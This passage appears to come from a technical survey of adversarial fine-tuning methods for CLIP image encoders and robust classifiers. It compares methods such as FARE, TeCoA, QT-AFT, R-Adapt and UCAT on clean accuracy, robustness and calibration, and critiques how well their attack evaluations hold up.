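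FARE kept more clean accuracy than any version of AdvFLYP, with 59.45%, but its robust accuracy was only 20.97%. This baseline looks weak, because Schlarmann and colleagues reported 60.5% clean and 38.0% robust accuracy for the same encoder and budget, on a partly different list of datasets. They trained with ten attack steps, while Xing and colleagues used two, which may be too few for FARE. At the start of training, the distance that FARE's attack maximizes is zero on the clean image, so the first step has no gradient unless the attack begins from a random point. If the stronger FARE results carry over to these datasets, AdvFLYP has no clear advantage over FARE in clean or robust accuracy.

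Making the fine-tuning more like CLIP's pretraining improved clean accuracy in one of two further tests. Increasing the web data from 100,000 to one million pairs raised the full method's clean accuracy from 53.66% to 55.84% and its robust accuracy from 31.79% to 37.74%. Training the text encoder as well, as CLIP's pretraining does, lowered clean accuracy to 53.81%. Xing and colleagues suspect that this distorts the text encoder unnecessarily, because the attacks change only the images.

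### Separating the loss, the captions and the images

AdvFLYP differs from TeCoA in its loss, texts and images. To test the loss separately, Xing and colleagues used the contrastive loss on ImageNet with class prompts. Clean accuracy was 51.66%, close to TeCoA's 51.35%, and robust accuracy fell from 32.17% to 31.23%, so the contrastive loss alone doesn't explain the gain. One problem may be that over a fifth of the images in a random batch of 256 share their class with another image, and the loss pushes these images away from text identical to their own. But Goyal and colleagues found that correcting for such overlaps made ordinary fine-tuning worse.

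To test the effect of captions, Xing and colleagues had a vision-language model describe every ImageNet training image, then trained on the descriptions with both penalties. Robust accuracy was 36.93%, compared with 33.88% for ImageNet labels with the same penalties and 37.74% for web image-text pairs. Captions thus seem to account for about three of the 3.9 points gained, and web images for less than one, though Xing and colleagues emphasize the remaining advantage of web data. They don't report the captioned-ImageNet model's clean accuracy on other datasets, so it is unclear whether captions or web images better preserve CLIP's original abilities.

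### Captions that direct the attack (QT-AFT)

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* offers a more direct comparison for clean accuracy. Its method, QT-AFT, keeps the ImageNet photographs and adds captions of about 50 words, written by a vision-language model. The loss is FARE's distance plus ten times the image-to-caption half of the contrastive loss. The attack maximizes this sum, so it looks for perturbations that move an image away from both its original embedding and its caption.

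The captions change what the attack damages. On clean ImageNet images, the average similarity between an image and its caption is 0.313. TeCoA's attack lowers it to 0.203, FARE's to 0.157 and QT-AFT's to 0.091. An encoder trained against QT-AFT's attacks must therefore preserve details that a class name omits, such as colours and backgrounds.

The table compares ViT-B/16 encoders trained at 4/255. The accuracies are averages over 16 zero-shot datasets, with 1,000 images from each.

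| Training on ImageNet | Clean (%) | Robust at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FARE | 50.3 | 22.4 |
| FARE with class labels | 49.7 | 23.3 |
| FARE with captions (QT-AFT) | 51.6 | 25.8 |

Replacing labels with captions on the same photographs raises clean accuracy by 1.9 points. Accuracy rises from 27.4% to 40.1% on Cars and from 33.0% to 44.2% on Food101, but drops from 35.9% to 30.6% on Flowers. Class labels work better on the training classes, and switching to captions lowers accuracy on ImageNet itself from 58.0% to 51.9%. Captions seem to preserve more accuracy outside those classes.

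QT-AFT's advantage over FARE is less certain. In a second evaluation on the full test sets, FARE had slightly higher clean accuracy (51.10% against 50.73%), though QT-AFT remained more robust under PGD-10. QT-AFT's clean accuracy also varied from 50.9% to 52.3% depending on the captioning model, a range as wide as its original lead over FARE.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* also tests which words matter. Keeping only the nouns lowered clean accuracy from 51.6% to 51.1%, while removing the nouns or shuffling all the words lowered it to 49.9%. Much of the benefit for clean accuracy may therefore come from naming several things in a picture instead of one.

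### Training on COCO captions (DAFT)

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, combine captions with FARE's distance in a similar way. Three of them had previously developed PMG-AFT. Their method, DAFT, uses COCO, whose photographs come with human-written captions and often show several objects. For an attacked image $x'$ with caption $t$, the caption part of the loss is

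$$\max\big(0,\; \cos(\phi(x'),\psi(t^-)) - \cos(\phi(x'),\psi(t)) + 0.2\big),$$

where $t^-$ is the caption from the rest of the batch that best matches the attacked image. Training stops moving the image once its own caption leads this rival by 0.2. FARE's distance enters with a weight of 0.5.

Wang and colleagues retrained the other methods on COCO too, using ViT-L/14 and a budget of 4/255. The table gives averages over 11 zero-shot datasets.

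| Method | Clean (%) | Robust at 2/255 (%) | Robust at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 40.4 | 26.9 | 16.5 |
| PMG-AFT | 40.1 | 26.5 | 16.8 |
| FARE | 58.3 | 37.7 | 21.6 |
| DAFT | 57.4 | 38.9 | 23.0 |

DAFT's robust accuracy is just over one point higher than FARE's, but its clean accuracy is 0.9 points lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that this slight decline occurs because caption supervision pushes attacked images further from clean ones. DAFT also scores lower on clean images in LLaVA, where its average captioning score is 80.8, compared with 82.7 for FARE.

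These results also suggest that the choice of images matters even when training uses no text. FARE uses no captions or labels, but it lowered clean accuracy by 18.1 points when trained on COCO, compared with 12.0 points when Schlarmann and colleagues trained the same encoder at the same budget on ImageNet. The comparison is rough because the test datasets differ.

DAFT's ablation may not isolate the benefit of captions. Robust accuracy at 2/255 falls from 38.9% to 26.5% when category labels replace captions, but the label variant's scores on classification, captioning and question answering all match PMG-AFT's to the decimal. The row may therefore describe PMG-AFT, which lacks FARE's clean-image target, instead of DAFT with labels. The ablation also omits clean accuracy.

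### An experiment to isolate captions

Only QT-AFT compares the clean accuracy of captions and labels on the same images, and its gain over labels is modest. Research on ordinary training also gives reason to be careful about crediting language. For *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images and trained the same type of image encoder on them with either the text or class labels. Greater variety in the training images made the model more robust to natural changes, such as drawings or unusual backgrounds, but using text did not. They did not study adversarial attacks, but their design could be used to compare captions and labels in adversarial fine-tuning.

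A similar experiment could adversarially fine-tune four CLIP models, one for each combination of image source (ImageNet or the web) and text (captions or labels). Fang and colleagues have already shown how to label web images by searching their captions for class names. All four models would need the same loss, attack, number of images and number of updates. Comparing captions with labels on the same images would measure the effect of the text, and comparing the two image sources with the same kind of text would measure the effect of the images. Training FARE on both sets of images would provide a check, since any difference between those models would have to come from the images. Each model would need several runs, because many of the reported gains in clean accuracy are only one or two points.

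## Changing only the early layers (R-Adapt)

FARE, TeCoA and AdvFLYP use different losses and training data, but all three update the whole image encoder. R-Adapt leaves all of CLIP's pretrained weights unchanged. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who developed it, argue in *What Makes VLMs Robust?* that adversarial fine-tuning makes an encoder robust mainly by changing its first layers, while changes to later layers mostly reduce accuracy. They therefore add two small components at the start of the encoder.

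### How fine-tuned encoders differ from the original

The CLIP image encoder used here is a transformer. An embedding layer turns each patch of the image into a vector, and a series of blocks then processes the vectors. Each block has an attention module, which passes information between patches, and a small network that processes each patch separately. Both add their output to their input, so information can also bypass them.

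Nie and colleagues first compared the original CLIP with FARE and TeCoA encoders over the first 12 blocks. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when two layers treat the same pairs of images as similar. If the matrices $K$ and $L$ hold the centred dot products between all pairs of images in two layers, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KK)\,\mathrm{tr}(LL)}}.$$

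The first block of the robust encoders did not resemble any block of the original. The original's earliest blocks were most similar to roughly the third to sixth blocks of the robust encoders, which suggests that fine-tuning had moved the detection of edges and textures to later blocks.

The next experiment replaced the original encoder's modules with FARE's, one after another from front to back. On Caltech256, a set of object photographs, replacing the embedding layer alone raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from 0% to 55.0%. Replacing the first attention module as well raised it to 80.7%, and later modules added little. The pattern was similar with TeCoA's modules and on four other datasets.

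On datasets far from the fine-tuning data, such as flowers, food and cars, clean accuracy instead kept falling as FARE's or TeCoA's deeper layers replaced the original ones. This result does not depend on any attack, and suggests that much of the damage on such datasets comes from the middle and deep layers. The evidence is indirect because the hybrid encoders combine layers that were never trained together, and that mismatch may cause some of the loss.

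Nie and colleagues also examined the two modules that seemed to matter most. FARE's embedding layer responds more strongly than the original CLIP's to gradual changes across a patch and less strongly to fine detail. Its first attention module gives almost the same output for every image. The average cosine similarity between its outputs for random photographs and for a plain white image was 0.95, compared with 0.37 in the original CLIP.

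In FARE, this module attends mostly to white or blank areas. Nie and colleagues suggest that such areas absorb small perturbations, but an attacker can still darken a white pixel by the full perturbation budget. The module's nearly constant output is a simpler explanation, because an attack can change little at that point.

### The filter and the anchor

R-Adapt imitates both changes. A Gaussian filter blurs the image slightly before it reaches the encoder, multiplying each spatial frequency by $\exp(-D^2/2D_0^2)$. Here $D$ is the number of times a pattern repeats across the image, and $D_0$ is usually 40. A pattern that repeats 80 times keeps 14% of its strength, while one that repeats 10 times keeps 97%.

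The second component is the anchor, a fixed matrix $A$ with one vector for each position in the encoder's input sequence. It changes the output $h$ of the first attention module to

$$\hat h = \alpha A + \beta h.$$

The variants differ in where the anchor comes from and how much of the original output they keep.

| Variant | Source of the anchor | α | β | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-free | Original CLIP's response to a white image | 1.2 | −0.8 | None |
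| Model-guided | A robust model's response to a white image | 1.2 | 0 | None, but needs a robust model |
| R-Adapt+ | Original CLIP's response, then optimized | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2,000 attacked ImageNet images |

The model-guided variant discards the first attention module's output, so information about the image reaches later layers only through the residual connection around that module. The robust model supplies only the anchor. R-Adapt+ trains the anchor and no other parameters, using the standard classification loss on labelled images for ten epochs, and then uses the same anchor for every dataset.

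### Accuracy on 16 datasets

Nie and colleagues trained the baselines on all of ImageNet at 4/255. The table gives average accuracy in percent over 16 datasets, including ImageNet.

| Method | Clean | APGD, 4/255 | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 49.6 | 48.2 | 48.4 |
| TGA-ZSR | 56.3 | 50.2 | 49.6 |
| FARE | 56.2 | 52.8 | 53.7 |
| R-Adapt, training-free | 66.2 | 48.4 | 39.2 |
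| R-Adapt, guided by FARE | 64.5 | 55.6 | 53.8 |
| R-Adapt+ | 67.0 | 57.2 | 53.5 |

APGD is AutoAttack's version of PGD, used here with the cross-entropy loss. Nie and colleagues label their main robustness results "AutoAttack", but the averages match those they report for APGD alone. Under plain PGD, R-Adapt+'s lead over FARE disappears, and the training-free variant falls nine points behind TeCoA.

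R-Adapt+ preserves clean accuracy well, losing 2.8 points on average, while the three fine-tuned baselines lose between 13.5 and 20.2. On EuroSAT's satellite images, where most methods lose heavily, its accuracy falls from 54.8% to 45.6%. Its accuracy on Food101 falls more than on most datasets, from 90.8% to 81.5%.

Retrieval results were similar. On Flickr30k, the original CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 86.0% of clean images, compared with 83.6% for R-Adapt+ and 78.3% for FARE. Under attack at 4/255, R-Adapt+ and FARE were almost equal, at 77.5% and 77.3%.

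R-Adapt+ also works inside LLaVA. Nie and colleagues counted a caption or answer as correct if it identified the original object, so their test cannot detect small losses in quality. On clean images, undefended LLaVA scored 100%, while LLaVA with R-Adapt+ and an anchor trained at 16/255 scored 99.3% for captions and 98.3% for questions. Under an attack of the same size, R-Adapt+ raised caption accuracy from 21.3% to 85.3% and answer accuracy from 22.6% to 79.4%.

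### Whether the attacks accounted for the defence

A robustness test should attack the complete defended model. For R-Adapt, that means computing gradients from the class scores back through the encoder, the anchor and the filter to the pixels. Nie and colleagues do not say that they did this.

Suppose a score is three times one pixel value minus twice its neighbour. An attacker who raises the first pixel by ε and lowers the second by ε increases the score by 5ε. If a filter first replaces both pixels with their average, these changes cancel and the attack has no effect. But an attacker who knows about the filter can raise both pixels by ε, which raises the average, and therefore the score, by ε. Someone who tested only the first attack would wrongly conclude that the filter gives complete immunity.

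R-Adapt's components are easy to attack in this way. The blur is a linear operation and the anchor is a constant, so neither blocks gradients. A slowly varying perturbation passes through the blur almost unchanged and reaches the original, vulnerable encoder. Yet in the ablation, the blur alone raised robust accuracy on Caltech256 from 0% to 57.5%, a surprisingly large gain if the attacker could adapt to the blur.

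The baselines' results also suggest that the attack was weak. At 4/255, FARE kept 94% of its correct answers and TeCoA kept 97%. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked their own encoders, also trained at 4/255, with two versions of APGD at 100 iterations each, FARE kept about 53% and TeCoA about 59%. The lists of datasets differ, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

One possible explanation is that Nie and colleagues built the attacks against the original CLIP and tested every model on the same attacked images. This fits their results for FAB, the part of AutoAttack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation. FARE scored 54.8% at both 2/255 and 4/255, and R-Adapt+ scored 62.4% at both. Attacking the original CLIP could produce the same small perturbations at either budget, whereas attacking a robust model directly should usually succeed more often at the larger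 budget. Poor attack settings could also have produced these results. The code might show which explanation is right, but the public repository, Summu77/R-Adapt, listed it as "coming soon".

A related doubt is that the anchor in R-Adapt+ may learn to counter a fixed set of training attacks but remain vulnerable to new ones. The training objective optimizes it on a given set of attacked images, without the inner maximization of adversarial training. For a version built on Qwen3-VL, another vision-language model, Nie and colleagues generated all 2,000 attacks before training began.

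If the test attacks did not target the defended models, the robust averages measure resistance to attacks made for another model. They could still be relevant when an attacker has access only to the original CLIP, but they would not be comparable with the robust accuracies of methods that were attacked directly. In the replacement experiment, FARE's embedding layer might raise accuracy only because perturbations built for the original layer no longer work on the new one. The clean accuracies would remain valid, but the original CLIP already has high clean accuracy, so R-Adapt's value depends on robustness that these tests would not establish.

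There is a precedent in object detection. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) retested a defence called AARD, whose developers had reported a detection score of 41.5 under attack. When the attack used smaller PGD steps with the same budget, the score fell to 0.7, below the 1.3 of an undefended detector.

### Training only half of a ResNet-50

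Li and colleagues tested the importance of early layers more directly. They took a ResNet-50 classifier pretrained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and divided it by depth into two parts with about the same number of parameters. They then adversarially trained one part for 80 epochs and froze the other.

| Part trained | Clean (%) | Robust, PGD-20 at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 80.64 | 38.56 |
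| Deep | 76.22 | 9.88 |

Training the shallow part gave better clean and robust accuracy. Li and colleagues explain that perturbations tend to grow as they pass through a network, so it helps to suppress them early. If the frozen early layers have already amplified a perturbation, it is harder to suppress in the later layers.

This result supports R-Adapt's general idea with a simpler design, since the model has no added filter or anchor that could be left out of an attack. But "shallow" covers much more of the network in this experiment. The last of ResNet-50's four stages contains over 60% of its parameters, so an equal split puts roughly the first three stages in the shallow part. The experiment shows that training only the final layers works poorly, but it cannot show that robustness comes from the first layer or two.

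### Fine-tuning the least critical layer (RiFT)

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, start from a classifier that is already robust and try to recover clean accuracy. Their method, RiFT, measures how much damage a small change to each layer could do. For layer $i$ with weights $\theta_i$, its criticality is

$$\max_{\|\Delta_i\|_2 \le 0.1\|\theta_i\|_2} R(\theta+\Delta_i) - R(\theta),$$

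where $R$ is the loss on attacked images and $\Delta_i$ changes only that layer. To save computation, RiFT builds the attacks once and then searches for the worst weight change.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the least critical layer was in the second of four stages, and the worst change to it lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points. The most critical layer was in the last stage, and the worst change to it lowered robust accuracy by 53.03 points, nearly all of the model's robustness.

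RiFT fine-tunes only the least critical layer on clean images. It then mixes the old and new weights, choosing the ratio that gives the highest clean accuracy while lowering robust accuracy by at most 0.1 points. On this ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 81.46% to 83.44%, while robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255 stayed at about 53.6%. Across three architectures, the average clean gain was 1.2 points on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.9 on TinyImageNet. These figures may be slightly too high, because Zhu and colleagues selected the fine-tuned weights by their test accuracy.

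The choice of layer made little difference to clean accuracy. Fine-tuning the most critical layer, the last layer or the whole network also gave a clean accuracy between 83.3% and 83.6%, but each lowered robust accuracy by about one point. Choosing the right layer therefore helped preserve robustness while clean training recovered some accuracy.

All three studies found that some layers matter more for robustness than others, so limiting which layers change can improve the balance between clean and robust accuracy. However, RiFT's most critical layer is near the end of the network, whereas the other two studies emphasize earlier layers. These findings can both be true because criticality measures how easily changing a layer can destroy robustness, not whether that layer created it. Even if early layers suppress a perturbation, damage to a late layer can still cause the network to misclassify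 the image.

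## The CLIP methods under the same attack and training data

A weak attack can make a defence look much stronger than it is, and papers on CLIP differ in their attacks and other choices. The table shows these choices for the main published results of three methods.

| | TeCoA | PMG-AFT | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
| Fine-tuning images | ImageNet | TinyImageNet | ImageNet |
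| Training budget | 1/255 | 1/255 | 2/255 or 4/255 |
| Training attack | PGD-2 | PGD-2 or PGD-10 (descriptions differ) | PGD-10 |
| Datasets in the average | 16, including ImageNet | 16, including TinyImageNet | 13, without ImageNet |

The published clean accuracies of FARE and PMG-AFT can't be compared fairly, because the two methods were evaluated on different tests and FARE trained against perturbations twice as large (2/255 rather than 1/255). FARE lowers the original CLIP's average clean accuracy from 73.1% to 67.0%, a loss of 6.1 points, while PMG-AFT lowers it from 60.0% to 55.7%, a loss of 4.3 points.

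A method can perform worse as a baseline than it did in its original paper. *AGFT* notes that PMG-AFT's default settings may not suit ImageNet because its developers chose them for a smaller dataset. It therefore retunes the learning rates of both PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* also notes that TGA-ZSR's original set-up performs worse on ImageNet. Some papers don't retrain the baselines. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) takes its baseline figures from Yu and colleagues and reports higher clean accuracy than PMG-AFT on every dataset. However, Yu and colleagues' clean accuracy for PMG-AFT was well below the original result, which made it easier to beat.

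### How the attack changes the ranking

Wang and colleagues tested the same models with PGD-10 and AutoAttack, both at 1/255. The table gives average robust accuracy in percent over 16 datasets.

| Model | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 17.38 | 1.74 | 10% |
| TeCoA | 26.96 | 10.33 | 38% |
| PMG-AFT | 31.95 | 17.91 | 56% |

Undefended CLIP seems almost two-thirds as robust as TeCoA under PGD-10, but it is only about one-sixth as robust under AutoAttack. The drop from PGD-10 to AutoAttack also varies greatly by dataset. On SUN397, TeCoA falls from 19.21% to 0.21%, while PMG-AFT falls from 24.23% to 14.47%.

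Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026, *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*) and Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026, *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*) later retrained both methods with the same encoder, dataset and budget. All robust accuracies below are for AutoAttack at 1/255, though Lu and colleagues ran only two of its four attacks.

| Tested by | TeCoA clean (%) | PMG-AFT clean (%) | TeCoA robust (%) | PMG-AFT robust (%) |
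|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 46.99 | 55.71 | 10.33 | 17.91 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 43.08 | 37.42 | 23.64 | 26.69 |
| Lu and colleagues | 43.83 | 53.72 | 28.74 | 17.88 |

PMG-AFT compares differently with TeCoA in each group's tests. In the original test, it has higher clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found it more robust but less accurate on clean images, and Lu and colleagues found the opposite. The 16-point gap in clean accuracy is too large to come only from Zhang and colleagues leaving TinyImageNet out of their averages. As in the earlier retests, a higher learning rate may explain more of it.

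Lu and colleagues' results also show why PGD can overestimate a model's robustness. They ran 100 steps each of PGD and the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which is designed to raise the score of the strongest wrong class above that of the correct class. TeCoA's robust accuracy barely changed, from 29.86% under PGD to 29.25% under CW. PMG-AFT's dropped from 31.63% to 22.25%, and AutoAttack lowered it further. PGD evidently missed many adversarial examples for PMG-AFT, so PMG-AFT's small lead over TeCoA under PGD was misleading.

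### Semantic-aware fine-tuning and a comparison on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues also compared the methods, including their own SAFT (semantic-aware adversarial fine-tuning), after training on ImageNet. SAFT changes the text that the attack targets. In a test on six animal classes, attacks built against a single prompt such as "A photo of a dog" always lowered the image's similarity to that prompt, but only 64.8% lowered its similarity to richer descriptions from a language model. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on single-prompt attacks leaves the encoder less robust.

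For each class, SAFT has a language model write several descriptions and keeps the five that CLIP's text encoder places closest to the class name. With $x'$ as the attacked image and $t_y^{(m)}$ as the descriptions of the correct class, the basic loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\cos\big(\phi(x'),\psi(t_y^{(m)})\big).$$

The attack raises this loss and training lowers it. The average of the five similarities equals the dot product of the image's direction with the average of the five text directions. The descriptions therefore act as a single target, and an attack can succeed by lowering the image's similarity to only some of them.

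In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues built SAFT on TGA-ZSR's loss, so TGA-ZSR is the right baseline for judging the descriptions. SAFT-L uses a text-only language model, while SAFT-M uses a model that is also given five photographs of each class. The table gives averages over 15 zero-shot datasets for ViT-B/32 encoders. All adversarial training used PGD-2 at 1/255, and the test attack was PGD-100, also at 1/255.

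| Method | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.54 | 7.85 |
| TeCoA | 53.58 | 31.29 |
| FARE | 58.29 | 30.86 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.99 | 32.78 |
| TGA-ZSR | 62.43 | 28.95 |
| SAFT-L | 63.14 | 30.82 |
| SAFT-M | 63.69 | 31.67 |

The individual results show that the robust averages for CLIP and the four older methods also include ImageNet. Removing ImageNet would change these averages by at most about 0.3 points.

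Zhang and colleagues describe the CLIP baseline as fine-tuned on clean data, so comparing the other methods with it mainly measures the effect of the attacks. TeCoA loses 9.0 points of clean accuracy, PMG-AFT 7.6 and FARE 4.3, while TGA-ZSR loses almost none.

SAFT-M averages 1.2 points higher than the CLIP baseline in clean accuracy, but nearly all of this difference comes from the tissue images in PCAM, where SAFT-M scores 57.86% and the baseline does worse than guessing, at 41.45%. Without PCAM, SAFT-M averages 64.1% and the baseline 64.0%. SAFT-M has therefore kept the baseline's clean accuracy, which is still a good result, but has not improved on it.

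Zhang and colleagues trained all these models for only one epoch because they had limited computing resources. Their TeCoA encoder scored 52.4% on clean ImageNet images, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues reached 70.3% with the same encoder and budget but a different recipe. Better settings might therefore change the ranking.

SAFT's gain in robustness also depends on the number of descriptions. Zhang and colleagues trained SAFT-L on TinyImageNet with one to ten descriptions per class and tested it on four datasets. Clean accuracy hardly changed, but robust accuracy was 45.4% with four descriptions, 53.2% with five and 48.6% with six. TGA-ZSR averages 47.1% on the same datasets, so SAFT-L beats it in only five of the ten settings. This uneven pattern suggests that five descriptions may suit these tests rather than work well in general.

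### Telling preservation from a weaker defence

A method can keep high clean accuracy by changing the encoder very little, but this also leaves the encoder easy to attack. Comparing methods with about the same robust accuracy rules out this explanation. In the ImageNet comparison, FARE's robust accuracy is only 0.4 points below TeCoA's, while its clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher, so under this attack FARE has preserved more of CLIP's ability.

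Dong and colleagues also found very similar robustness in their AutoAttack tests, where TeCoA averaged 37.6%, FARE 37.2% and PMG-AFT 38.1%. When robust accuracies are this close, clean accuracy is a fair way to choose between methods.

SAFT-M has higher clean and robust accuracy than TeCoA, FARE and TGA-ZSR. Compared with PMG-AFT, its clean accuracy is 8.7 points higher, but its robust accuracy is 1.1 points lower. A stronger attack could change this ranking. In the TinyImageNet experiments, SAFT-L's lead over TGA-ZSR in robust accuracy shrank from 3.9 points under PGD-100 to 1.2 under AutoAttack.

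When robust accuracies differ more widely, a simple mixture of models is a useful baseline. If a system sends a random half of its images to undefended CLIP and the other half to TeCoA, its expected clean and robust accuracies are halfway between those of the two models, even if the attacker knows which model will receive each image. Changing the proportions gives every point on the straight line between the two models. A new method should do better than this line, because anyone with both models can reach it without further training.

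The table shows the results of this test for models that Lu and colleagues trained on TinyImageNet at 2/255 and attacked with AutoAttack at the same budget. UCAT is their own method. The last column gives the robust accuracy of a mixture of CLIP and TeCoA that has the same clean accuracy as the model in that row.

| Model | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Mixture's robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
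| Original CLIP | 64.45 | 0.07 | – |
| TeCoA | 36.72 | 19.48 | – |
| PMG-AFT | 53.32 | 2.06 | 7.9 |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.25 | 12.30 | 7.9 |
| UCAT | 45.21 | 20.67 | 13.5 |

PMG-AFT keeps 16.6 points more clean accuracy than TeCoA, but in this experiment its high clean accuracy mostly reflects a weak defence. Sending 60% of images to undefended CLIP and 40% to TeCoA would give the same clean accuracy and almost four times the robust accuracy. TGA-ZSR has nearly the same clean accuracy as PMG-AFT but beats this mixture, and UCAT beats TeCoA on both clean and robust accuracy.

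At 1/255, PMG-AFT did slightly better than the equivalent mixture in Lu and colleagues' tests (17.9% against 15.2%), so its failure at 2/255 may be due to settings that don't suit the larger budget. Because one trained model shows only one of the trade-offs a method can reach, a fuller comparison would train each method with several budgets or penalty weights and plot robust accuracy against clean accuracy. A method whose curve lies above another's is more robust at every level of clean accuracy they share. Wang and colleagues drew such a plot for PMG-AFT, but with only one point per method, so it compares individual models rather than whole trade-offs.

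### Calibration as something else to preserve

Many uses of a classifier depend on its confidence as well as its accuracy, for instance when a system passes uncertain cases to a person. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of its answers given with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into groups by confidence:

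$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group $b$, out of $n$ in total, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are the group's accuracy and average confidence.

Lu and colleagues found that attacks at 1/255 lowered both CLIP's accuracy and its uncertainty on most of their 16 datasets. They measured uncertainty by how widely CLIP spreads probability across the classes. The drop in uncertainty makes sense, because an attack that keeps raising the loss after the answer has changed will push more probability onto wrong classes. A system that asked a person to check only uncertain images would therefore miss many of the attacked ones.

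UCAT (uncertainty-calibrated adversarial fine-tuning) tries to correct this by preserving information that class probabilities discard. If $s_k$ is an image's cosine similarity to class $k$, UCAT treats

$$\alpha_k = \exp\left(\frac{s_k+1}{0.07}\right)$$

as the amount of evidence for that class. Lowering every similarity by 0.1 leaves the class probabilities unchanged but divides all the evidence by about 4.2. Together, the values $\alpha_k$ define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, which is narrower when there is more evidence. UCAT adds to TeCoA's loss the KL divergence from the model's Dirichlet distribution for the attacked image to its distribution for the clean one. The penalty resembles PMG-AFT's consistency term, but it also responds to changes in the total evidence.

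In Lu and colleagues' ablation on TinyImageNet at 1/255, TeCoA's loss alone gave 43.83% clean accuracy. Adding a term to match the Dirichlet distributions raised it to 54.17%, while matching ordinary class probabilities in the same direction raised it only to 45.05%. Matching the Dirichlet distributions also raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack, from 28.74% to 30.58%. Reversing the direction of the Dirichlet divergence lowered clean accuracy to 36.72%.

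UCAT did much worse on the satellite images in EuroSAT. Its clean accuracy was 19.29%, compared with 42.66% for the original CLIP, and its robust accuracy was 2.26%, compared with 11.42% for TeCoA. Lu and colleagues suggest that CLIP learned too little about such images for the penalty to preserve much.

Lu and colleagues measured calibration on models trained at 2/255 and attacked with AutoAttack. UCAT had a lower calibration error than the other fine-tuning methods and the highest robust accuracy. Both results matter, because a classifier that guesses between two equally common classes with 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated without being useful.

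Low calibration error under attack also doesn't guarantee that a model keeps the original CLIP's calibration on clean images. Multiplying all its similarities by a positive constant would change its confidence but not its answers, so fine-tuning could damage calibration without reducing clean accuracy. To detect this, researchers would need to report calibration error on clean images before and after fine-tuning, alongside clean accuracy.

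## Staying close to pretrained weights and normalization statistics (TWINS)

A developer who needs a classifier for a single dataset, such as photographs of birds, does not have to preserve CLIP's zero-shot predictions. But if the backbone was robustly pretrained, its robustness is worth keeping, and fine-tuning can destroy it. The methods in this section mainly try to preserve that robustness, with varying effects on clean accuracy.

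Starting from robustly pretrained weights can itself help clean accuracy. In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) adversarially fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Stanford Dogs, a set of photographs of 120 breeds. Clean accuracy was 60.09% with robust pretraining, 41.99% with standard pretraining and 7.27% with random starting weights.

### Penalties on weights and features

The most direct way to stay close to a pretrained network is to penalize distance from its weights. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, proposed the penalty

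$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\|w-w_0\|_2^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\|v\|_2^2,$$

where $w$ are the backbone's current weights, $w_0$ its pretrained weights and $v$ the weights of the new head. Ordinary weight decay pulls every weight towards zero. If training has moved a weight from 2 to 1.8, weight decay pushes it down further, while this penalty pushes it back towards 2.

The penalty consistently worked better than weight decay in ordinary fine-tuning on clean images, but this comparison did not measure robustness. A variant multiplies each squared change by an estimate of how strongly that weight affects the original network's predictions, allowing larger changes to weights that matter less.

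Another option is to penalize changes in the network's features. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) first examined which parts of a network make it robust. They reset the last few blocks of robust CIFAR classifiers and retrained them on clean images. Robustness survived when they retrained only the final blocks, but dropped suddenly when they included earlier ones. They concluded that robustness comes mainly from the features, which fine-tuning should therefore preserve.

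Their loss for a clean image $x$ with label $y$ is

$$L = -\log p_y(x) + \lambda\,\|h(x)-h_0(x)\|_2,$$

where $h$ and $h_0$ are the new and original networks' features just before the head. This resembles distillation from a clean model in ARREST, except that here the frozen network is robust and training uses no attacks. The table shows results for a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned on clean CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy is for PGD-20 at 8/255.

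| Feature penalty λ | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07 | 0.61 |
| 0.001 | 86.15 | 4.70 |
| 0.0025 | 81.90 | 15.42 |
| 0.005 | 79.35 | 17.61 |
| 0.1 | 73.39 | 18.62 |
| Backbone frozen, only the head trained | 72.05 | 17.70 |

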